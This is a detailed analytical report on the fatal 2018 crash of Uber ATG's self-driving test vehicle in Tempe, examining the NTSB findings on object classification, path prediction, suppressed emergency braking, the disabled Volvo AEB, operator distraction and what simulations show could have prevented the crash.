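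Journalists covering the release interpreted it in two ways. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, reported that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers" and quoted the *Vehicle Automation Report* on the omission from the design. McCausland (2019), in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*, made a stronger claim, quoting an NTSB document to report that the car lacked "the capability to classify an object as a pedestrian" except near a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* made the same claim in almost the same words, without quotation marks.

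McCausland attributes the quotation only to "one of the NTSB documents". It does not appear in the *Vehicle Automation Report*, the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* or the NTSB's one-page *Crash Summary Report* (2019). It may come from one of the docket's factual reports on human performance, the vehicle or the onboard recordings. In the same passage, McCausland puts the decision to brake at 1.3 seconds before impact, as the 2018 preliminary report does, whereas the *Vehicle Automation Report* gives 1.2. This faintly suggests that the source was a docket document that still used the earlier timeline, but McCausland may instead have combined several documents.

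The final report contains both versions, so it did not resolve the matter. Its factual section repeats the explanation from the *Vehicle Automation Report* almost unchanged. Its analysis states that the software "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them the goal of crossing midblock. The analysis attributes the misclassifications to the difficulty of identifying objects, which it describes as a challenge for any automated driving system.

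The version in the analysis is more convincing. Both documents set out a rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks, which ATG would not have needed if the software could not classify anyone there as a pedestrian. Both also describe the software as classifying objects by combining sensor data, giving priority to certain sensors and to recent observations. They mention location only when describing how the software assigns a goal. The NTSB's formal finding refers to the system's inability "in this crash" to classify the pedestrian correctly, which would be a strange qualification if the software could never classify someone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian.

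However, the crosswalk explanation remained in the final report after editing, and the investigators who wrote the report had access to ATG's engineers. The log is consistent with the explanation, since the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian in roughly fifty lidar readings. But the bicycle or the effect of darkness on the cameras could also account for that. Distance to a crosswalk may also have been one piece of evidence among several, making the pedestrian label less likely midblock but not impossible. The published descriptions don't support this possibility, but it would explain why the same investigators wrote both sentences.

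### Changes to path prediction after the crash

ATG had revised how its software predicted paths by the time it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. The changes directly addressed some of the assumptions, but it is unclear whether they addressed the others.

| Assumption in the software of March 2018 | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Each object belongs to one class at a time | None, though ATG improved the detection of pedestrians and bicycles |
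| Vehicles and bicycles in a lane follow the lane | No new goal, but the software now uses all earlier positions |
| An object with a new class has no past | Removed, since tracking history now survives a change of class |
| Unidentified objects do not move | Not stated |
| Pedestrians set out to cross only at crosswalks | Removed, since midblock crossing is now a possible goal |

The sources differ on how the revised software treats midblock crossings, just as they differ on the original fault. McCausland quotes Uber as having told the NTSB that it now included "jaywalkers among its recognized objects", which makes them sound like an additional class. The NTSB's operations report calls "jaywalking" "a variable", which is vague. The path prediction section of the *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the retained history but no new goal. Only the NTSB's final report is specific. It says that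 the revised software can assign a pedestrian detected outside a crosswalk the potential goal of crossing the road there. This fits the view that the earlier software lacked a goal rather than a class, although the final report was the last of these documents and the NTSB may have settled on one account by then.

According to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, ATG had planned some of the changes before the crash, but the report does not identify which ones.

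With the classes that the software actually gave Herzberg, the crossing goal would have been irrelevant, and only the retained history could have made a difference. If her classification had been correct but unstable, either one could have produced a crossing path. When ATG re-simulated the crash with newer software, that software classified her as a pedestrian, so the result cannot show how the new prediction rules would have handled her if she had still been classified as a bicycle.

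The rule that treated objects classed as "other" as static is the hardest to assess. According to the final report, the revised software generates paths from an object's class and all its previous locations. If that applies to every object, an unidentified one that has moved 6 feet in a second should no longer count as static. But the NTSB never states that ATG dropped the static rule, and an object without possible goals might still get no path. The final report mentions the new crossing goal only for pedestrians. If only pedestrians have it, the software would predict that a cyclist will cross the road midblock only if the cyclist's previous locations outweighed the assumption that bicycles follow their lane.

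## Suppressed braking and the reliance on the human operator

The ADS registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, yet the Volvo lost only about 4 mph before it hit Herzberg. Much of that came from slowing for the turn. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported in May 2018 that the car did not slow down because its "built-in emergency braking feature was disabled". That phrase conflates two systems. ATG's ADS could brake, but its rules restricted hard braking in an emergency. Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB), a factory-installed system that brakes to avoid or soften a collision, was off whenever the ADS was driving.

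### ATG's rules for an emergency

ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or a jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is the rate at which braking builds up, so a low limit makes the car brake smoothly but delays hard braking. According to the NTSB, the Tempe police found that the Volvo could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that stretch of road, above the 7 m/s² limit.

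When the ADS detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The delay ended early if the operator took over, but the ADS did not alert the operator when it began. If the hazard was still there after the delay and the maximum permitted braking could prevent the collision, the ADS braked up to that limit. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

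Under these rules, a situation was an emergency only if the permitted braking could not prevent the collision. One second later, the car would be closer and moving almost as fast, so the same braking would be even less adequate. The ADS could therefore brake to its limit only if something changed during that second, such as the obstacle moving away or the software revising its predicted path. If a real hazard stayed on course, the rules always led to the alert and the gradual slowdown.

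ATG told investigators that it introduced action suppression because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard needlessly may be hit from behind. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving ATG vehicles in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. It did not report how many of those 25 followed sudden braking, or how often the software raised false alarms. It accepted that briefly suppressing a planned motion may be reasonable in a developmental system.

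But the risk of false alarms explains only the one-second wait. When the wait ended, the software still detected a hazard but planned only a gradual slowdown. The NTSB concluded that the rule against braking to soften a collision increased the risk of testing on public roads, but it gives no separate reason for the rule. ATG may have expected the operator to be braking by then.

### The preliminary and final accounts

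In its preliminary report of May 2018, the NTSB described a simpler arrangement. Citing Uber, it said that emergency braking was "not enabled" under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour, and that the system was "not designed to alert the operator". It gave the threshold for emergency braking as 6.5 m/s², not 7. The final report instead described a system that used action suppression, made braking depend on whether it could prevent the collision, and issued an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

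"Not enabled" was wrong about the mechanism, but the practical difference was small. The alert is a correction to the earlier account, though it came too late to be useful. The operator had already looked up about a second before impact, so the alert could not have drawn her attention back to the road.

Some later news reports were also inaccurate. Krisher, a journalist covering the NTSB's findings in November 2019, wrote that Uber's own system "didn't have the ability to brake automatically", but the ADS stopped at traffic lights by itself and was slowing for a turn at the time of the crash. IEEE Spectrum reported that the system alerted the operator as soon as action suppression began. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* does not settle that point, but the final report states that no alert sounded until the one-second suppression period was over.

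### Braking from 1.2 seconds

A rough calculation shows how much the restrictions mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact the Volvo was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. The speeds in the log put it about 22.3 metres (73 feet) from the point of impact. To stop in that distance, it would have needed a constant deceleration of

19.3² ÷ (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s².

This deceleration is above ATG's limit of 7 m/s² but below the roughly 9 m/s² that the police measured. In theory, the car could have stopped about 5 feet short of Herzberg if its brakes had reached full force instantly, but all brakes take some time to do so.

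The jerk limit was the tighter restriction. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the impact was 1.2 seconds away. Even without action suppression, the ADS could not have reached its maximum deceleration before impact. After the crash, ATG raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which cuts the build-up to 0.35 seconds. The table compares the recorded outcome with estimates for immediate braking under each limit.

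| Case | Hardest braking before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded, with action suppression | Not recorded | 39 mph |
| No suppression, jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | About 6 m/s² | About 35 mph |
| No suppression, jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 7 m/s² | About 23 mph |

The two estimates assume that braking starts from zero. The Volvo was already slowing for the turn at about 1.2 m/s², and if emergency braking had built on that, the impact speeds would have been about 30 and 22 mph. The car would not have stopped in time in either case. With the higher jerk limit, it would have reached Herzberg's path about a quarter of a second later. She would have walked less than a foot and a half in that time, probably not enough to clear the front of the car.

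Removing action suppression alone would therefore have made a modest difference, but also raising the jerk limit would have made a large one, because a car at 23 mph has just over a third of the kinetic energy it has at 39 mph. The slower collision might have been survivable, but ATG's rules treated it as no better than the one that happened.

From 44.8 mph, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within both of the original limits, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. If only a stop could prevent the collision, any conflict the ADS found less than 2.1 seconds before impact was by definition an emergency. The ADS first found a conflict about 1.5 seconds before impact, too late to stop within those limits.

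A straight-line forecast could have shown the conflict 3.9 seconds before impact, when the Volvo was still 243 feet away. Braking at less than 3 m/s² would then have stopped it in time, and no emergency rule would have applied. The braking limits suited software that predicted hazards early, so they offered little protection when prediction failed.

### Volvo's automatic emergency braking

Volvo's system, marketed as City Safety, warned the driver before braking, and the version in the test vehicle could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals as well as vehicles. According to the NTSB, it could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at speeds up to 43 mph, and could slow the car by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. The Volvo was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph for most of the approach, but Volvo's later simulations suggested that the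 system would usually have prevented the crash.

Volvo gave ATG the access it needed to switch these functions off automatically whenever the ADS took control. Both companies told investigators that the systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if the AEB and the ADS both tried to brake.

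These were real obstacles to running both systems at once, but ATG and Volvo could solve them. By the time testing resumed in December 2018, ATG had moved its own radars to another frequency, and the companies had agreed when each system would take priority. Before the crash, ATG could also have kept the AEB off and given the ADS the same abilities. It did not, and the NTSB concluded that ATG had removed a layer of safety redundancy without fully replacing it. No federal standard prevented ATG from turning off the AEB, because the United States did not require cars to have it.

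The AEB could have served as a check on the ADS. It had its own means of detecting people, so it did not depend on the ADS to classify Herzberg correctly or predict her path. It too could recognise only certain kinds of object, but the two systems would not necessarily have made the same mistake at the same moment. According to the NTSB's operations report, ATG's internal audit after the crash recommended an independent system of this kind that would brake automatically in common situations where a collision was imminent.

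Switching off Volvo's systems disabled the collision warning as well as the AEB. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, it also disabled a function for detecting driver alertness. The operator would have had the warning and the alertness function if she had been driving the car herself.

### The operator as the remaining safeguard

ATG relied on the vehicle operator to notice what the environment model missed. It required operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal so that they could take over at once. According to the NTSB, ATG assumed that an attentive operator would recognise a hazard and intervene in time.

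Even an attentive operator would have had little information about what the ADS was doing. While the car was moving, a tablet on the dashboard showed the route and the car's progress along it. The NTSB does not mention any display of the objects the software had detected or the paths it predicted for them. An operator who saw Herzberg would have had no obvious way to know that the software expected her to stay in the next lane. The first clue would have been that the car was not slowing down.

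ATG also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. In Tempe, though, the misclassifications helped cause the emergency. An operator who waited for unmistakable danger would have lost some of the time in which gentle braking was enough.

The ADS did alert operators in other circumstances. About 19 minutes before the crash, it warned that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. Green argues that the operator would normally have expected a similar request to take over if there was a problem ahead. Her experience with the ADS may have encouraged that expectation, but ATG had trained her on the system's limitations and told her to watch the road.

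An alert when action suppression began would probably not have prevented the crash either. Green quotes a textbook range of 0.6 to 1.25 seconds for a driver to respond after detecting a pedestrian straight ahead. Impact was 1.2 seconds away, so even the fastest response in that range would have left only 0.6 seconds for braking.

The operator also had to use the tablet to tag unusual events and problems with the car, which made constant attention harder. Lina Karam, a computer engineering professor at Arizona State University, told the Phoenix radio station KJZZ (2018) that Uber's policy was contradictory because it relied on an attentive operator while requiring her to monitor data that took her attention away. The NTSB noted that operators occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. This was a flaw in the job, but it does not explain her distraction that night, because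 she did not touch the tablet during the last 19 minutes.

### Where the operator was looking

The best evidence of the operator's attention comes from a camera facing into the car. The NTSB analysed the 31.5 minutes when the Volvo was moving on public roads and found that she spent 34 percent of that time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down toward the bottom of the centre console. Her longest downward glance lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car at 45 mph to travel about a third of a mile. It happened on the first lap, on the same section of North Mill Avenue where the crash later occurred.

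In about the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. The final glance began about 6 seconds before impact, shortly before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds. The operator was therefore looking down during nearly all of the software's changes to Herzberg's classification and predicted path. She looked up at about the time action suppression began, too late to do more than take hold of the wheel.

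The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her bag and that she had been attending to the tablet. But video showed her placing a phone in the bottom of the console before the trip, and the streaming provider's records showed a television show playing continuously on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The phone was outside the camera's view, so the footage shows where she was looking but not the screen. Together with the streaming records, it still makes the phone by far the most likely explanation for her gaze.

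The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and prevent the crash, though Green disputes this figure. Whatever the exact margin, the operator's attention, which ATG relied on as a safeguard, was absent for most of the approach.

### From two operators to one

When the operator joined ATG in June 2017, each test vehicle carried two people. The second sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, recorded unusual events, called out road signs and pointed out abnormal driving. ATG phased out the second position in September and October 2017, and the operator began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

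ATG told the NTSB that using one operator instead of two was an operational decision that let it put more test vehicles on the road. It also argued that the new tablet made tagging simple enough for one person. The NTSB agreed that tagging had become easier but found that the remaining operator still had more to do than before. She also no longer had a colleague who could spot hazards and remind her of her responsibilities.

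The last of these losses may have mattered most. A second person could also have become inattentive while supervising the same reliable system, but would have found it hard to miss a colleague repeatedly looking down at a television show, and the colleague would have known that. Once the operator was alone, only recordings from the inward-facing camera could show what she was doing, and ATG's supervisors rarely reviewed them.

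Green's *Death By Uber 3* says that ATG cut the number of operators despite warnings from some employees. In a statement attached to the final report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg described dropping the second operator as automation complacency by ATG itself, because the company made that decision when testing seemed to be going well.

### Research on automation complacency

The NTSB cites evidence of automation complacency from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Because complacency grows as failures become rarer, improving an automated system can make its human supervisor less reliable. The operator in Tempe had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode, and each uneventful lap gave her more reason to expect another.

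Recent work on driving supports this, although much of it concerns ordinary drivers, not paid test operators. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) links slower reactions and reduced vigilance to the low mental workload of passive monitoring. Its proposed experiment uses silent failures, in which partial automation steers toward another vehicle without warning. In Tempe, the ADS likewise gave the operator no sign that it had misjudged Herzberg's path.

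Side tasks make the problem worse. *When Context Dominates* (2026) uses a psychological theory in which tasks compete for limited mental resources, so a driver who is doing something else has less capacity to monitor the road. A review of earlier research in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) adds that prolonged automated driving can make people sleepier and less engaged, particularly in monotonous conditions, and that drivers who respond quickly may still steer or brake poorly. ATG's hovering rule was weak in this respect because it shortened the time needed to reach the controls but did not help operators understand the situation.

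This research does not imply that a tired or bored operator will start streaming television. The NTSB called the 26.5-second glance a clear example of deliberate distraction, but it also described the Uber operator's prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to the term "complacency" because it places the fault in the person's mind, and considers a loss of vigilance inevitable when people passively monitor highly reliable systems.

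A lapse in attention may not be inevitable for any one person on any one trip. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) reports that people vary greatly in their ability to stay attentive. But ATG's design required an attentive operator on every trip, and its fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even if most operators watched the road most of the time, some lapses were practically certain, and sooner or later one would coincide with a hazard that the software had misjudged. Operator attention was therefore a poor substitute for the braking that ATG had restricted or switched off.

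### Changes to braking and supervision after the crash

By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, ATG had removed action suppression. It did so gradually, first shortening the suppression period to less than a second and checking the effect. The ADS could now brake up to its permitted maximum even when this would only make a collision less severe, and the jerk limit was four times as high. The NTSB reports no change to the 7 m/s² limit on braking itself. Volvo's collision warning and AEB stayed on while the ADS was driving.

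ATG also stopped relying on one unsupervised operator. Each vehicle again carried two operators, and a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. ATG limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a mandatory break after two.

ATG reported that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms, though the NTSB had only the company's statement as evidence. The report seems to undercut ATG's original reason for the one-second wait, but ATG was now testing in much easier conditions, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car using the new braking limits can stop in about 11 metres, compared with about 42 metres from 44.8 mph under the old ones. The ADS can therefore get much closer to an object before it has to brake hard,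 which gives it more time to rule out a false alarm. ATG's result does not show whether its software could have worked without action suppression at the speeds it drove in Tempe.

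## Simulations and track tests of what could have prevented the crash

Herzberg was walking across the Volvo's path, so the car could have missed her without stopping if it had arrived a little later. After the crash, Volvo, ATG, the Tempe police and several outside groups examined whether Volvo's AEB, ATG's revised software or an attentive person in the driver's seat could have caused such a delay.

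### How small a delay would have been enough

According to Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck*, the police calculated that Herzberg needed 2.1 more feet to get past the car. If the operator had braked, Herzberg would have had an extra 0.57 seconds, enough to walk 2.64 feet, so the police deemed the crash avoidable.

The 2.1-foot figure fits the other measurements. The police put the point of impact 8.14 feet into a lane 13.6 feet wide. An XC90 is roughly six and a half feet wide, so if the car was in the middle of the lane, its right side was about 2 feet beyond the point of impact.

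The delay she needed depends on how fast she was walking. The police used 4.67 feet per second, based on the last second before the collision, according to Green, who argues for 6.32. The straight-line estimate from the vehicle's log falls between the two. The last column below shows how much braking, beyond the slowing in the log, would have produced the delay if it had started 3.9 seconds before impact.

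| Walking speed | Time to walk 2.1 feet | Extra braking from 3.9 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4.67 feet per second (police) | 0.45 seconds | 0.8 m/s² |
| 5.7 feet per second (log) | 0.37 seconds | 0.7 m/s² |
| 6.32 feet per second (Green) | 0.33 seconds | 0.6 m/s² |

All three braking figures are lower than the roughly 1.2 m/s² at which the Volvo was already slowing for its turn. Hard braking could have started much later. At the 9 m/s² the police measured and the walking speed from the log, the brakes would have had to take hold just under a second before impact.

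But 2.1 feet would have cleared only Herzberg's body. The NTSB found marks from both bicycle tyres on the bumper, and the wheels of an adult bicycle are about three and a half feet apart. To get the rear wheel past the car, she needed between 3.5 and 6.5 feet, or about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. Gaining that time would still have required only 1 to 1.6 m/s² of extra braking, starting 3.9 seconds before impact.

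These figures also assume that she would have kept walking. The video shows her looking over her right shoulder toward the car about a second before the collision, and people who notice a car that close may stop or hurry.

Still, the software did not need to be certain that the pedestrian would cross before slowing the car, because a single slight slowdown does little harm. If it had treated a crossing as a real possibility 3.9 seconds before impact, the planner could have slowed the car slightly and waited for more evidence.

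### Volvo's emergency braking in simulation and on the track

Volvo simulated how its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking would have responded. It used the forward-facing video to create 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. In each simulation, she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, the sensors worked perfectly and the driver did nothing.

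The simulated system identified the pedestrian as on a collision path when she was 50 metres away. It sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

At 2.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was still in the left through lane, and ATG's software had just predicted that she would travel along it as a cyclist. In the simulation, Volvo's system had already detected a conflict by then. The car was only 50 metres from her when it did, so the system did not need the long forecasts that ATG's gentle braking depended on.

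The warning might also have helped. At 44 mph, the car needed about 70 feet to stop under the hardest braking the police measured. An operator who looked up at the sound, when the car was 164 feet from the point of impact, would have had almost a second and a half to start braking and still stop in time.

Volvo chose the 20 variations, and the NTSB does not report how likely each one was, so avoiding the crash in 17 of them does not imply an 85 percent chance of avoiding it. The assumption of ideal sensors is a bigger weakness, because ATG's software failed specifically at recognising a person with a bicycle at night. Volvo also had an interest in the result because it was testing its own product.

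One of the results is hard to reconcile with the system's stated limits. The car would have had to slow by more than 30 mph to hit Herzberg at less than 10 mph, but the NTSB gives the system's maximum reduction as 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. A reduction of 28 mph would have left an impact speed of about 16 mph. The NTSB does not explain the discrepancy.

Thatcham Research's track test used a car's real sensors rather than assuming ideal ones. A standard 2017 XC90, travelling at the speed of the Tempe car, had to recognise a motorised dummy that crossed the road pushing a bicycle. The AEB either avoided the dummy or significantly reduced the speed at impact. This is the most relevant test of Volvo's system, but the NTSB's final report describes it in only two sentences and does not give the number of runs, the impact speeds or the lighting.

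Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, had not tested the XC90's pedestrian braking, because it last tested that model before introducing that test. The NTSB therefore used Euro NCAP's results for a 2017 Volvo S90, a saloon with the same generation of safety technology. The S90 avoided hitting adults crossing from either side when it was travelling at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). When a child ran out from behind parked vehicles, the car avoided a collision only at speeds up to 40 km/h, though it made the collision less severe at speeds up to 60 km/h.

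At about 71 km/h, the Tempe car would have needed about 40 percent more distance to stop than at 60. The adult in the test who crossed from the far side, as Herzberg did, was running and had no bicycle. According to a comment on Allen's bicycle blog, Euro NCAP ran its far-side tests in daylight, and no public data existed for the Volvo at night. A blog comment is weak evidence, but if Thatcham also tested in daylight, the test data have a real gap.

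David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US safety group funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion without testing the crash itself. He said that if the system had been able to intervene, "the fatality may not have occurred" (Claims Journal, 2018).

Together, these results make it likely that Volvo's AEB would have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. They provide less evidence about the closed-world assumption, because the system covered both pedestrians and cyclists and did not depend on why Herzberg was in the road.

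### ATG's test of its revised software

When NTSB investigators asked how ATG's changes would have affected the crash, ATG simulated it with a version of its software from September 2018, six months after the crash. ATG reported that the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross into the Volvo's path and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. According to the NTSB's final report, this prevented the crash in the simulation.

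The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that ATG used the sensor data from the crash in the simulation, but the NTSB's final report says that ATG simulated the circumstances, including the surroundings and Herzberg's known positions. This matters because recorded data would contain the same incomplete and noisy view of a woman with a bicycle that the original software received, while a reconstructed scene could be easier to interpret.

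ATG was the only source for the result, and its engineers already knew what the software had to recognise. Passing this test does not show that the software would have handled a different person in a different place. Neither document reports how often the new version braked for people who then stopped. That matters because the new version classified Herzberg when she was still about 17 feet from the Volvo's lane and could still have stopped.

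The new version combined changes to classification, path prediction and emergency braking, and the *Vehicle Automation Report* also mentions "other changes", so the result cannot show which change prevented the crash. The timing makes the braking changes an unlikely explanation, because a car that starts braking 4 seconds before impact needs to decelerate at only about 2.6 m/s² to stop in time, well within ATG's old limits.

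The difference must therefore have come from perception or path prediction. A steady pedestrian label alone may have been enough, since under the March rules it could already lead the software to predict a crossing path. But the new software started braking within half a second of classifying her, and the old software might have needed longer to build a usable history.

### What an attentive driver could have seen

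Four nights after the crash, the Tempe police tested how far away a driver could see a pedestrian at the site. Associated Press (2018) reported that they used the same Uber vehicle and Herzberg's bicycle. An officer of about her height stood in the road in dark clothing, holding the bicycle, while another officer drove toward the site at 5 mph. The driver reported seeing the pedestrian from 637 feet.

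Green objects that the officer with the bicycle was in the wrong place. A car travelling at 44 mph is 637 feet away almost 10 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was probably still on the median. Green calculates that the car was only 322 feet away when she reached the officer's position, but this is an arithmetic error. The speed and time in the calculation give 222 feet, which makes the mismatch even larger.

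The documents also differ on where the officer stood. The NTSB places the officer just off the median curb, at the edge of the left-turn lane. Green places the officer 21.8 feet from the point of impact, which is nearly 20 feet from that curb.

The driver also knew that a pedestrian would be there. To allow for this and for differences between drivers, the police multiplied the distance by 0.67, 0.5 and 0.67 again:

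637.3 × 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 143 feet.

Police concluded that 85 percent of motorists could have seen Herzberg from there. The trade publication Heavy Duty Trucking reported that police also found an attentive operator could have stopped about 43 feet short of her. That would have required reacting in only about half a second. If the operator had taken 1.25 seconds to react, the car would have reached Herzberg's path half a second later than it did, traveling at about 15 mph. At any of the walking speeds in the table, she would have been out of the car's way by then, but her bicycle would not.

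Green criticises the multipliers as a "cookbook" method. The factor of 0.5 probably comes from a 1938 experiment in which drivers approached a dummy directly ahead of them, but Herzberg came from the side. Green also replaces the 637 feet with a sight distance of 350 feet, which reduces the corrected figure to 79 feet and leaves little more than a second to respond.

This replacement is mistaken. The NTSB gives 350 feet as the car's distance from Herzberg when the radar first detected her, and found that the operator would have had a clear view from there. It did not find that 350 feet was the greatest distance at which anyone could see her, so applying the multipliers to that figure makes the visibility look worse than the evidence supports.

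The NTSB made its own estimate without the police multipliers. It noted that drivers on a curve do not usually look outside their lane, so even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg at first. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and after that Herzberg was in the area that drivers normally scan. The NTSB calculated that the driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection. It rounded this range to 2 to 4 seconds.

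These figures seem slightly too low. They are close to 3.9 and 5.6 seconds minus the car's stopping time of 2.1 seconds, but a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at full speed. The Volvo needed about 70 feet to stop, which it covered in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph. By that calculation, the driver had about 2.7 seconds after the curve, or 4.3 seconds after the first detection, to start braking. Braking even later would still have delayed the car enough for Herzberg to walk clear.

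On the website Visual Expert, Green argues that the NTSB's conclusion about the operator contradicts the agency's own analysis. The contradiction is not clear, because the lower estimate already allows for the curve. Green's stronger objection is that the pedestrian would have been hard to notice. A pedestrian on a collision course stays at nearly the same angle from the driver, so her image hardly moves, and it grows quickly only in the last 0.5 to 0.75 seconds. Headlamps also point slightly to the right, away from someone approaching from the left.

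Those effects could delay detection, but Green goes too far in suggesting that most attentive drivers may have been unable to avoid the crash. The road was straight and lit, and Herzberg was crossing the adjacent lane. The evidence better supports the NTSB's more cautious finding that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. None of these tests measured how quickly an unsuspecting driver would have noticed her.

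### Object detectors and the released video

The dash-camera video seems to show Herzberg emerging suddenly from darkness. Kohli and Chadha (2018), in *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques*, ran four object detectors on the version that Uber released. The video runs at 24 frames per second. Herzberg's feet appear at frame 60, her full outline appears at frame 73, and the collision occurs at frame 95.

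Two neural networks, YOLO and RetinaNet, detected the pedestrian at frame 74, 0.86 seconds before impact. An older method detected her one frame later but raised many false alarms elsewhere. A third network, SSD, detected her only at frame 90. Techniques for brightening the images and increasing their contrast did not produce an earlier detection, and most of them made YOLO less reliable.

At 0.86 seconds before impact, the Volvo was about 50 feet away, too close to stop. Even YOLO, the fastest of the four detectors, processed fewer than nine frames per second on the researchers' computers, so none of them could have analyzed the video in real time.

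The study shows what these programs could extract from a poor recording, not what a driver or the car's sensors could detect. Kohli and Chadha acknowledge the video's low quality and unknown downsampling, which reduces a video's size and loses detail. Herzberg's feet become visible 1.45 seconds before impact in their copy, compared with about 2 seconds in the recordings the NTSB examined. The NTSB also warns that, because of the camera's lens and resolution, the video is unlikely to show what the operator would have seen. Radar and lidar had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, so the video does little to explain why ATG's software failed.

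By frame 87, YOLO had detected a person and a bicycle as two separate objects, while ATG's software gave the combination one class at a time. The study suggests that this assumption was a design choice, because a publicly available detector could represent both at once.

### Separating the causes

Testing one possible cause means changing it and leaving everything else the same. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) developed a tool that does this for the main components of a driving system, described in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*. They present their study as the first of its kind and use the Tempe crash to explain why the tool is necessary. They argue that an engineer cannot tell from the NTSB's account whether the wrong path came from a fault in prediction or from the misclassifications that prediction received.

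The tool reruns a failed simulation with perfect information in place of a component's output. For example, it can replace the perception component's labels with the true ones from the simulator. If the car no longer crashes, the tool attributes the crash to perception. No perfect planner exists, so the tool tests planning indirectly by making every other component perfect and checking whether the car still crashes. For components other than planning, it then searches for the last output that could have prevented the crash had it been correct.

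Wan and colleagues tested the tool on Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They used eight real bugs, seven of them in planning, and a set of faults they inserted themselves. The tool identified the right component every time and the right output in all but one case, usually within about 20 minutes. They did not run it on ATG's software, so their results provide no new evidence about the cause of the Tempe crash.

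The tool would probably also handle the Tempe crash poorly, because it assumes a single faulty component. Wan and colleagues justify this by arguing that two independent faults are very unlikely to cause the same failure. The faults in Tempe were not independent, since each change in the object's classification reset its tracking history.

Suppose the tool had ATG's software and a faithful simulation of the crash. Perfect perception would have supplied a steady pedestrian label and probably prevented the collision. Perfect prediction would also have prevented it, whatever the label. The tool checks perception first and stops when it finds a replacement that works, so it would attribute the crash to perception and never test prediction separately.

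Engineers could still separate the causes by applying the same method to individual rules. Three of ATG's changes are the main candidates: better classification, keeping an object's tracking history when its class changes, and assigning pedestrians the goal of crossing midblock. Including or omitting each change gives eight versions of the software to run on the same sensor data. The NTSB's reports give results for only two, the original software in the crash itself and the September version with all three changes.

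## What Uber knew about midblock crossings, and how the cause was assigned

By the time ATG resumed testing in December 2018, its software could treat crossing midblock as a pedestrian's goal. The company knew before this change that people crossed midblock. It had trained its vehicle operators to expect them, and the operators had encountered them on the road.

### Evidence that ATG knew of the hazard

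Training for vehicle operators lasted at least three weeks. In the second week, trainees drove on a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians. The NTSB says the exercises taught them to scan for people away from crosswalks as well as on them. The training also covered cyclists, animals and drivers who break the rules, according to its operations report.

The operator in the crash and some of her colleagues told investigators in interviews that they had encountered people crossing midblock while the ADS was driving. The factual section of the NTSB's final report describes these encounters as routine, while the analysis section calls them occasional. Both passages seem to rest on the same interviews, and neither gives a count. But the fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, so if only one trip in a hundred had included a midblock crossing, the total would have been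 about 500.

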